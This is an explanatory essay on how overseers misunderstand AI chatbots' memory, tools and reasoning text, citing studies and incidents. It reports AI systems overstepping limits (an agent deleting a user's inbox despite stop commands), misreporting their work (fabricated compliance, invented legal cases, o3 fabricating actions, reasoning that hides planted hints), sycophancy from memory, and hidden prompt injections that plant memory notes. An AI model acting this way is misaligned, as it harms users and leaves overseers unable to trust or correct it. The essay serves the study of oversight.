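*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes ChatGPT saves. Eighty regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their ChatGPT histories under EU data-protection law and donated them. The histories of 65 users contained notes, 2,050 in all. The researchers searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found that 4 per cent of the notes followed an explicit request. ChatGPT wrote the other 96 per cent unprompted, though the true figure may be a little lower because a word search can miss a request like "from now on, answer in French".

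Two larger audits found the same pattern. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 notes from 766 users and found signs that the user had requested the note in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found that more than 95 per cent of notes were unprompted among users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The audits appear to draw on much the same pool of donated histories, so they should probably count as one confirmation.

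The notes don't support the belief that ChatGPT forgets nothing. In the first audit, the conversations that produced at least one note contained 22,971 user messages, and only about one in eleven of those messages led to a note. The share across all of the users' conversations must be lower. The later systems can also use past chats that never produced a note, but OpenAI says they don't retain every detail either.

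The users' beliefs about the notes' accuracy were closer to the truth. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's history. It rated 77 per cent of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and the note read "User likes Nirvana". Some ratings were probably too low because the information came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't see. Two of the researchers checked 50 notes by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's ratings about 94 per cent of the time.

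The paper also reports that 84 per cent of the notes are "directly grounded" in what users said. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the figure is an average overlap between the words of a note and everything in the user's history, including earlier notes. Common words match easily, and a mistaken note can count as support for a later one. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47 per cent.

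These checks can show that a note goes beyond what someone said, but they can't show that an important instruction was never saved, which is often the greater danger for an overseer. Because the audits cover notes written with the "bio" tool, they are also a poor guide to the profile that ChatGPT has compiled since June 2026.

The interview and audit studies focused mainly on privacy, and none measured whether people accepted or rejected the chatbot's work. They show what some people believe and what the product stored, but not whether the mismatch leads people to miss errors. Showing that link requires other evidence, and some steps in the argument are still supported only by reasoning.

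### Corrections that fade

A person who believes that chats go straight into training has reason to think a correction is permanent. Suppose an accountant corrects a tax rate, and the chatbot uses the right rate for the rest of the conversation. This seems to confirm that the chatbot has learned the rate, but it is using the right rate only because the correction is still in the context. In a new chat a month later, the chatbot may use the old rate again, and an accountant who thinks it learned the right one will have stopped checking.

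The best field evidence that corrections fade comes from *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), in which 19 US adults used an emotional support assistant for 14 days. Six participants said it incorporated their feedback, but nine said their corrections didn't persist or that they eventually stopped correcting it. Twelve reported that the assistant forgot things. Six reported that it mixed up time or context, including one whose assistant treated an event from three days earlier as current.

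The assistant's design probably explains much of this. After each evening session, a model compressed the user's recent history into a memory of at most 150 words, which held only the two most recent corrections. A third correction therefore pushed out the first, however important the first was. Because the model updated the memory only in the evening, a morning conversation wouldn't yet be in it that afternoon. This may be why one participant had to "list it all over again" after a conversation earlier the same day.

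Commercial products have room for more than two corrections, but their users report mixed results too. One AI companion user interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) objected that the AI treated them as introverted in every situation, but found that explicit corrections could help. Another had to correct the AI after it made up a past romance for a character in a story.

These studies record failures that users noticed. An old tax rate in a long spreadsheet is harder to notice than an AI companion bringing up last week's bad mood, so users' reports may understate the problem in office work. Quan and colleagues also didn't measure whether participants had expected their corrections to last, or whether those who did checked less, so the link between the two is an inference. Another problem is that some participants stopped correcting the system, since an overseer who gives up on corrections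 will have to repair the same mistake each time it returns.

### Instructions that drop out of long jobs

An AI agent runs a model repeatedly, with tools, to work through a longer task such as sorting an inbox. Long tasks fill up the context. Most agent software then uses compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the software replaces the earlier text with the summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer receives it.

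In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. She described watching it "speedrun deleting" her inbox (Fortune, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she reported that the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was big enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

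This is one person's diagnosis of one incident, but it shows how a sensible trial can mislead an expert. If the test inbox never filled the context, no number of successful trials on it could have shown what would happen after compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They asked an agent running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletions.

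Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries, and its absence made a large difference:

| After compaction | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Summary lost the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |

In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. The researchers also reran the sessions from the same summaries and mailboxes, but had the user repeat the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Since only the message differed, this is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions. The remaining 13 sessions also show that an agent can break a rule that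 is in its context.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then inserted instructions into a range of long conversations and agent records. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of the instructions. Summaries of shorter texts kept far more, about 90 per cent for one set of 10,000-token agent records. Stricter wording and repetition helped somewhat. Instructions about how to do the work were kept least often.

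More capable agents seem to lose less. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions with an agent and found that 81 per cent of 269 user instructions survived the next compaction. But the summaries dropped only 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, compared with 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can recover what to build by rereading its own files, while an instruction like "don't touch this" may exist only in the conversation.

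The losses also build up, because the software makes each new summary from a context that begins with the previous summary. In a separate test, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 31 per cent of the rules and the tenth omitted 64 per cent, although the summary instructions explicitly included a request for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Newer models may do better.

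An overseer can't rely on the quality of an agent's work to show whether it has lost a rule. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well at their tasks whether the software compacted their context early and often or hardly at all. Losing a rule also doesn't always lead an agent to break it. In the program-rebuilding test, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't be why they began.

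The experiments show that instructions disappear and, in the inbox case, that losing them changes what the agent does. They used scripted messages and existing records, so they don't measure what overseers believe. Yue's account comes closest to showing what an overseer believed, since she gave the agent her real inbox after good results on a small one.

### A new chat as a second opinion

Some of the Chinese interviewees opened a new chat to reset a stuck chatbot, which works if the mistake was only in the context. A user who does this could easily go on to ask a new chat the same question and treat its agreement as confirmation, as if consulting a second doctor.

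With memory on, though, the second chat may start from the same notes as the first. If a note wrongly records that a firm is exempt from sales tax, both chats can give the same wrong invoice total. Two answers that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time will both be wrong only 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. If a shared note causes all the errors, both will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the second answer won't help the user check the first.

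Memory can also tilt answers towards the user's views. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes research at MIT and Penn State that compared several models with and without memory, using the interactions of 38 people. Memory made the chatbots more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, even when they were wrong, and to mirror their values or political beliefs. A user who argued for a business plan in one chat may therefore find it praised in a new chat that seems independent of the first.

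According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user can start a temporary chat without personalisation, which leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. The same model weights still produce the answer, so an error that comes from training will probably recur. A source document or a colleague who hasn't seen the first answer is a better check.

The research described by CJR measured memory's effect on answers, and people in the interviews opened new chats to escape a bad context. It seems likely that people accept more wrong answers because two chats agree, but neither source tested this.

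### Assuming that nothing is kept

The opposite mistake is to assume that the system remembers nothing from earlier chats. Zaman and Hoque discuss this as a privacy problem, since people who expect a health question to stay in one conversation may say more than they otherwise would. It also matters for oversight, because someone who makes this assumption has no reason to check whether a reply draws on an earlier chat.

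One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* found personal academic information in materials the AI had prepared about someone else. Garimella found identifying details about people other than the user in 5.8 per cent of notes, including children's names and spouses' employers. An overseer who checks a reference letter only against the facts supplied that day could miss a detail that is true of someone else.

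Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's notes tended to turn temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. Someone who once asked about a week of bad sleep could later get advice suited to a chronic insomniac without knowing why. Users can delete notes, but according to CJR, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that deleted memories sometimes resurfaced.

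Other people can also plant notes. CJR reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described more than 50 hidden prompts that 31 companies had placed in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Such a prompt tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A buyer who later asks for a neutral comparison in a new chat may get one that a supplier has influenced.

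For standing instructions, though, believing that nothing carries over is the safer error. A person who believes this will repeat the important rules every time, which takes a few seconds and protects against a missing note.

### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a manager at a design firm has connected a chatbot to the firm's email. On Monday, while working on a proposal, the manager types, "Send nothing to clients without my approval," and never mentions it again. On Friday the manager writes, "Please clear the outstanding client replies." If the Monday instruction has lapsed, the chatbot may send the emails before the manager sees a draft.

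Monday's message didn't change the weights, and any later training on the conversation wouldn't create a dependable rule for one firm's email.

The instruction stayed in the context throughout Monday's conversation. If the manager continues the same chat on Friday and it has stayed within the length limit, the product will send the instruction to the model again, word for word. If the product has compacted the chat, the instruction can take effect only if every summary since Monday kept it. Summaries of real coding sessions lost this kind of instruction, a rule about what not to do, more than a third of the time.

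In a new chat, the instruction has to come from product memory. The product must have stored it, and later revisions must not have weakened it from a prohibition to a preference, such as "User likes to review client emails". The product must then copy it into the context of Friday's chat, and the model must follow it. If each of these four steps worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the model would follow the instruction in only about 66 per cent of new chats.

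| Friday's situation | Where the instruction is | Does it still bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Same chat, within the length limit | In the context, word for word | Yes, if the model follows it |
| Same chat, after compaction | In the summary, if it survived | Uncertain |
| New chat, with the rule in a saved note or custom instruction | In product memory, for copying into the context | Probably |
| New chat, memory on, nothing saved explicitly | Perhaps in the background profile | Uncertain |
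| Unpersonalised temporary chat, or a colleague's account | Nowhere the model can use | No |

Asking "Do you remember my rule about client emails?" is a poor test of whether the system will recall the rule during a task. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for past context when this is likely to improve a reply, and a question that names the rule may retrieve a note that the instruction "clear the outstanding replies" would not. A yes in one chat also doesn't show that the system will recall the rule in the next.

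Repeating the rule in Friday's request takes little effort and ensures that it reaches the model. But in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had repeated the instruction. For messages that nobody can take back, the manager needs a control outside the model, such as an email connection that lets the chatbot save drafts but not send them.

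## Believing that an answer was looked up, run or checked

A chatbot can write "The standard VAT rate in Portugal is 23 per cent" after opening the tax authority's website, or from its weights alone, and the sentence looks the same either way. A total looks the same whether ordinary software calculated it or the model predicted it token by token. A model can also write "I tested this script" without testing it. An overseer who wrongly believes that an answer was looked up, calculated or tested will underestimate the chance of an error and check less.

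This belief is narrower than the database theory that 45 per cent of Americans chose in the Searchlight survey. Someone can know that an LLM predicts words and still assume that the product searched the web before answering a specific question.

### Asking for things the chatbot couldn't do

O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such assumptions in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without any tools, so it couldn't search the web, run code, open files, produce images or recall earlier conversations. Because its configuration is public, the researchers could be certain, as they couldn't with most chat logs, that anyone who asked it to open a link was asking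 for something impossible.

The researchers started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code and used language models to flag candidates. After removing duplicates and conversations that included other languages, they read the remaining 754 themselves. In 450 of these, the user wrote as if the chatbot had at least one capability it lacked. The most common was internet access, in 221 conversations. Users often gave the chatbot a link to documentation, and one told it to "read these links carefully and learn from them". Users treated it as a calculator in 85 conversations, asked it to run code in 84, asked for a picture or other non-text output in 62, and referred to an earlier session in 8. A few users expected it to act on their own computer, to know the latest version of a programming library, or to obey a command such as "clear".

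The 450 conversations are about 4 per cent of the total, but the true share is probably higher because the screening will have missed some. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the researchers flagged 50, or 10 per cent, though they used a broader list of misconceptions and agreed only moderately on how to apply it. Some beliefs also don't show up in logs, since a user who thinks every answer comes from a web search, for instance, has no reason to ask for a search.

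O'Brien and colleagues call what they found "potential" misconceptions because a request is only indirect evidence of a belief. They marked 79 of the 450 conversations as possible coursework. A student who pastes in "Click Run and read the output in the console" is repeating a teacher's instruction and may have no view on whether a chatbot can click Run.

### From refusal to fabricated compliance

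Some of the chatbot's replies corrected these users. Others were fabricated compliance, in which the chatbot replied as if it had done something it couldn't or didn't do. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of reply, and one conversation could contain several.

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | A user asked whether the chatbot had called a function, and it replied that it could write code but not run it |
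| Answer with a qualification | The chatbot wrote a program to extract data from a web page it hadn't seen, and added that the details depended on the page's structure |
| A different task | A user asked for 56 to the power of 79, times 9,206, and got a Python script instead of a number |
| An attempt with no mention of limits | The chatbot worked out the Earth's effective temperature as 0.6 kelvin, close to absolute zero, when the usual answer is about 255 |
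| Fabricated compliance | A user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one |

The chatbot fabricated compliance in many ways. It gave one user "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. It told another user that its code had been "tested against another website to ensure functionality". When a user asked which of eleven numbers add up to 389, it wrote a script and an "Output" block with two combinations. Both add up to 389, so someone who checked only the addition would have accepted them, but each includes a number that wasn't on the user's list.

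In another conversation, a user asked for a program to read a weather dataset and gave a link to it on Kaggle, a site where people share data. The chatbot couldn't open the link, so it guessed that the file had columns called Month, Day, Hour and Date, but the file had a single column for the date and time. When the user reported the resulting error, the chatbot replied that the columns "do not exist in the dataset" and told the user to make sure the data had loaded correctly. It didn't mention that it had invented the names. A user who believes that the chatbot read the file will look for the fault in the file.

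A chatbot's guesses can also be correct. When a user linked to the Titanic passenger list, a dataset that many programming tutorials use, and asked for code to analyse it, the chatbot got the column names right without opening the link, presumably because they were common in its training data. The user would have seen the same column names if the chatbot had opened the link.

The researchers found an explicit refusal in only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7 per cent). They searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses subtler admissions. They didn't count the other kinds of reply, so the logs don't provide a rate of fabricated compliance. To see whether users repeated a request in a later conversation, the researchers treated each internet address as one person, which is only an approximation.

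| What the user expected | Conversations | With an explicit refusal | Addresses with the same expectation in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | 221 | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |
| Algebra | 85 | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Code execution | 84 | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the chatbot refused least where compliance was easiest to fake. A text-only system can easily produce a plausible summary of a web page but not a plausible photograph. The comparison is complicated because, for algebra, code and non-text output, they left out users who seemed happy to get Python code instead. This probably raised the refusal rates for all three, but it can't fully explain the differences, because the rates within those three still range from 25.9 to 62.9 per cent.

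The last column of the table fits the idea that people learn from failures they can see. Nobody who asked for a picture asked again in another conversation, while the 26 addresses from which users repeatedly expected internet access produced nearly half of such conversations. Another possible explanation is that people stopped using the chatbot after an obvious failure but had a reason to come back after a convincing fake. The logs don't show which explanation is right.

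Some users noticed the chatbot's errors. One ran the chatbot's script for counting a neural network's parameters, got 6,565,536, and asked why the chatbot had given 7,155,072. The chatbot attributed the difference to "human error" in manual calculations. The user who was told that the Earth is close to absolute zero moved on to the next problem. Most conversations contain no sign of checking, but users may have checked elsewhere, so the study can't show how often people relied on these answers.

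### Whether it can search, and whether it did

Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so much of what these users expected in 2023 is no longer a misconception. Today an overseer usually needs to know whether the chatbot used a tool for a particular answer, which is harder to keep track of because it can change from one message to the next.

Suppose a chatbot searches before answering 80 questions out of 100, and is wrong 2 per cent of the time when it searches and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. It will make 5.6 errors on average, 4 of them in the 20 answers it gave without searching. An overseer who assumes that it always searches will expect only 2 errors. An overseer who reads the log of tool calls can find about 70 per cent of the errors by checking just those 20 answers.

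A chatbot's own account of what it did is a poor substitute for a log of its actions. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, which found that it "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests". When users confronted it, the model produced elaborate justifications. The finding shows that made-up claims of this kind didn't end with the simple chatbots of 2023, but it doesn't show how often current models make them, because OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since then.

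Even a search that took place can give people too much confidence in the answer. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, by Brachman and colleagues, 24 employees of a large international technology company looked for information using an agentic chatbot, one that selects which tools to call. According to a summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*, 17 participants talked about the chatbot's search capabilities, and only 9 mentioned concepts such as language models. Participants were highly confident in answers that were wrong, and many judged answers by simple features such as length.

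O'Brien and colleagues, who also discuss the study, add that users commonly expected the chatbot to follow fixed rules, like a decision tree or a database lookup, but a language model chose the tools by the same probabilistic process it uses to write text. Users also expected the answers to come only from what the chatbot had retrieved, not from its training data, and they based their confidence on its search-like behaviour.

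These users were partly right, since the chatbot could search. They were mistaken about the last step, in which the model writes the answer. The model can misread a page it has retrieved or fill a gap from its weights, and the visible search steps don't show when it has done either. Source links could help an overseer notice, but people don't always look at the information a product offers. Of the 16 participants who wanted to know more about the system's logic, only 11 opened the details when they were available.

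The study had no comparison group that saw answers without the search steps, so it can't establish that the steps caused the confidence. Older research on spreadsheets, which O'Brien and colleagues cite, makes a causal effect plausible. Seeing a spreadsheet produce values made people more confident in them, even with no indication that the values were right. If search steps work the same way, part of the effect may not be specific to AI.

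### What the lawyer in Mata v. Avianca believed

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued an airline over an alleged knee injury on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, needed federal cases to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing it. His firm's legal research service gave him only limited access to such cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and knew of from press reports and his family. When the judge questioned him under oath, Schwartz testified that he had "falsely assumed" ChatGPT was "like a super search engine" (Judge P. Kevin Castel, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, 2023).

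His prompts fit that description. He first asked ChatGPT to argue his side, and it replied with general statements and no cases. He then typed requests like "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", the way one might narrow a database search. ChatGPT produced cases to match his requests, with judges' names, docket numbers and quotations.

Schwartz also asked for the full decisions, but got only what ChatGPT called a "brief excerpt" of each. In his declaration to the court, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published, he explained that he thought the excerpts were meant to highlight the passages relevant to his search. He couldn't find one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, when he looked for it himself. "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he recalled thinking. "Maybe it's unpublished." Someone who believes ChatGPT is a search engine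 can explain away a missing case as a gap in other databases, so Schwartz's check failed to expose the error.

At some point the lawyer asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. A search of either would not have found them. ChatGPT had generated this assurance the same way it generated the cases, which is why asking a model about its own work is unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which some programmers similarly relied entirely on asking the model to explain its code.

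It isn't clear that the assurance ever misled Schwartz, because he gave the court two accounts of it. In May 2023 he presented ChatGPT's replies as the reason he had trusted the cases. In June he said that he had questioned ChatGPT only after a court order on 4 May made him suspicious, and that its replies confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the shift as evidence of bad faith. He also rejected Schwartz's claim that he couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing cases until the May order. Avianca's lawyers had reported in March that they couldn't find most of the cited cases, and in April the court had ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies.

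Schwartz testified that if he had known ChatGPT could fabricate cases, he "obviously never would have submitted" them. Surveys and chat logs don't provide such a direct statement that a false belief caused someone to accept false output, but this one comes from a lawyer who was trying to avoid sanctions. His belief that ChatGPT was a search engine plausibly explains the first filing, on 1 March. It explains the affidavit of 25 April much less well, because the affidavit included excerpts from the invented cases even though Schwartz had by then looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it.

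Peter LoDuca, who signed the filings because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court, also let the cases through. He read the first filing for style and looked up none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Teaching LoDuca how ChatGPT works wouldn't have helped unless he had also known that Schwartz was using it.

Careful reading might have caught the problem without any knowledge of AI. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about being refused a seat on a flight. Checking that each case existed would have caught the invented ones but not every error, because almost none of the real decisions the filing cited supported the points it cited them for. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

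### Invented citations since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually invented citations. It also includes some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90 per cent of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British tracker had 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

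The problem may now be easing. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures could still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. But the totals don't show whether the lower figures come from better technology, more checking by lawyers, or judges no longer remarking on every fake citation.

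The database also can't show how many of these people thought an AI system had searched for their cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most were representing themselves in court. Some may have had no easy way to check a citation, whatever they believed. The explanations people give once caught don't help much either; one New York lawyer, for example, blamed viruses and malware on his computer.

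A lawyer who thinks of an AI research tool as a kind of search engine is now often partly right, because many legal tools retrieve real documents before the model writes an answer. The answers can still contain invented material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Charlotin's database lists LexisNexis as the tool in an April 2026 New York case with seven invented citations, and CoCounsel, another legal research product, in a California case with one. The entries don't record whether either tool had retrieved anything for those citations, which a lawyer reading the draft would also need to know.

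An ordinary web search can now produce the same problem. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at England's Crown Prosecution Service decided to continue a case against a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written reasons referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*, that doesn't exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the reference is understood to have come from an AI response generated during an internet search. If that is right, the prosecutor did search, but she relied on text that an AI had generated.

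The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The false citation came to light only in October, after the service disclosed her reasons and the boy's lawyers looked for the case. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome. The service had cited a fictitious case to that court before, as Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*.

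## Reading displayed reasoning as a record of how the answer was reached

A log of tool calls can show whether a chatbot ran a search, but most of the work behind an answer happens inside the model, where the overseer can't see it. Instead, the overseer often gets text that describes the work. For example, a tax adviser might read "First I'll find the taxable income, then subtract the allowance" above a figure for the tax due. Such lines may well have helped to produce the figure, but they can also leave out whatever decided it or describe a calculation that never happened. An adviser who treats them like the working in a pupil's exercise book, as is natural, will accept the figure if they look sound.

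### Where the text and the computation can differ

| Text on screen | How the product gets it | Why it can differ from the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model generates it before the answer | Most of the computation never becomes words, and material in the context can affect the answer without a mention |
| Reasoning summary | A model shortens the reasoning text for display | It inherits the gaps in the reasoning text and adds its own |
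| Self-explanation | The model generates it after the answer, when someone asks | The reasoning text may be gone from the context, and the wording of the question can steer the reply |

Reasoning text is the best candidate for a record of how the model reached its answer, because it comes before the answer and can influence it. But the model also computes the answer from everything else in the context. If the user's message includes a guess, the guess can change the answer directly, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning text will mention this.

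Some products show even less than a summary. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) mentions brief status labels such as "planning" and "evaluating", from which an overseer can learn almost nothing about what the model computed.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When the model added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one computation estimated the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out its last digit. The estimate put the sum in the nineties, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

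When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

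Checking this explanation wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because carrying the 1 is a correct method and gives the same answer. The mismatch matters when someone uses the explanation to predict what the model will do next. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a user who believed the explanation would expect long sums to be as reliable as short ones.

The researchers also found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning text. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out its steps, and its internal activity included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote as if it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that would lead to that answer. The missing calculation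 is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than the working backwards, because Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

### Whether models mention a planted hint

Tracing takes hours even for a short prompt, so researchers more often test faithfulness from outside the model. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. After confirming that the models were using the hints, the researchers counted how often the reasoning text mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. For a group of more troubling hints, including a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41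 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

Brevity doesn't explain these omissions, since the unfaithful texts were longer on average than the faithful ones. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the model is asked which food or condition increases cancer risk, a hint points to fish, and the model explains at length why fish is correct.

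Reasoning text that does not mention a hint is therefore only weak evidence that the answer did not depend on one. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers depend on a hint, and the reasoning text mentions it in 5 of those 20. Of the other 95 answers, 15 still depend on a hint, so the absence of a mention lowers the estimated chance of dependence only from 20 per cent to about 16.

More recent tests suggest that a model's final answer reveals even less than its reasoning text about how it reached that answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the reasoning text mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8 per cent neither did. Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), found the widest gap in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hint in 93.0 per cent of its reasoning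 texts and none of its answers. These figures are approximate because they come from searching for words like "professor" and "grader", and a model can mention a professor's opinion without relying on it.

The companion study also used another model as a stricter judge of faithfulness. By that measure, GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9 per cent with a median of 951 reasoning tokens, while OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 56.9 per cent with a median of 3,818. The length of the reasoning is therefore a poor guide for an overseer judging whether it is a full disclosure.

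The difference between 84.9 per cent and the 25 per cent from 2025 does not show that models have become more open. Young reports that the choice of classifier alone can move a faithfulness score by up to 30 points. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds that a model may give the hinted answer when it would have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose a model gives 100 hinted answers and mentions the hint in 35, but would have given 30 of the other 65 anyway. Its faithfulness score is 35 per cent across all 100 answers, but 50 per cent across the 70 that the hint caused.

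The products that most overseers use are harder still to test. When a company withholds the raw reasoning text, outside researchers can examine only a summary. If a hint is missing from the summary, they can't tell from the summary alone whether it was also missing from the raw text.

### Which earlier sentence the next one depends on

Reasoning text can also shape an answer in ways that readers don't expect. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. They took texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had generated for 15 school arithmetic problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate the next sentence. If its meaning changed, it depended on the removed sentence. They turned off random sampling, so nothing else could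 have caused the change. A separate language model compared the meanings, and the researchers found no mistakes in a sample of 200 comparisons.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered the same 50 questions, for a total of 4,000 responses. Each question showed a problem and the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the one marked sentence whose removal would change the target. They could also see the beginning of the sentence that would replace the target. High scorers earned a bonus.

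Participants picked the right sentence 29.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. A technical background, a higher degree, frequent use of AI and more time on a question made no detectable difference.

Agreement among participants did not guarantee a correct answer either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct on 10 of the 25, or 40 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 42 per cent, but the introduction and results both give 40, which must be right because no whole number of questions out of 25 makes 42 per cent.

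Participants scored higher on DeepSeek's texts (37.8 per cent) than on Qwen's (20.9 per cent). The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that something in those texts led people to choose the wrong sentences. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

One question was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and asked for his weekly total. The reasoning went roughly like this, with the four options marked:

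- **A.** James is doing sprints.
- **B.** The problem gives three sprints, three times a week, at 60 metres each.
- The model needs to find the weekly total.
- **C.** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D.** "First, let's understand the components here."
- James does three sprints per session, three times a week.
- **Target:** "Each sprint is 60 meters."

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres. Without C, the model began "So first, maybe I should find" instead of producing the target. It still produced the target when B was removed, presumably because the distance was also in the problem itself.

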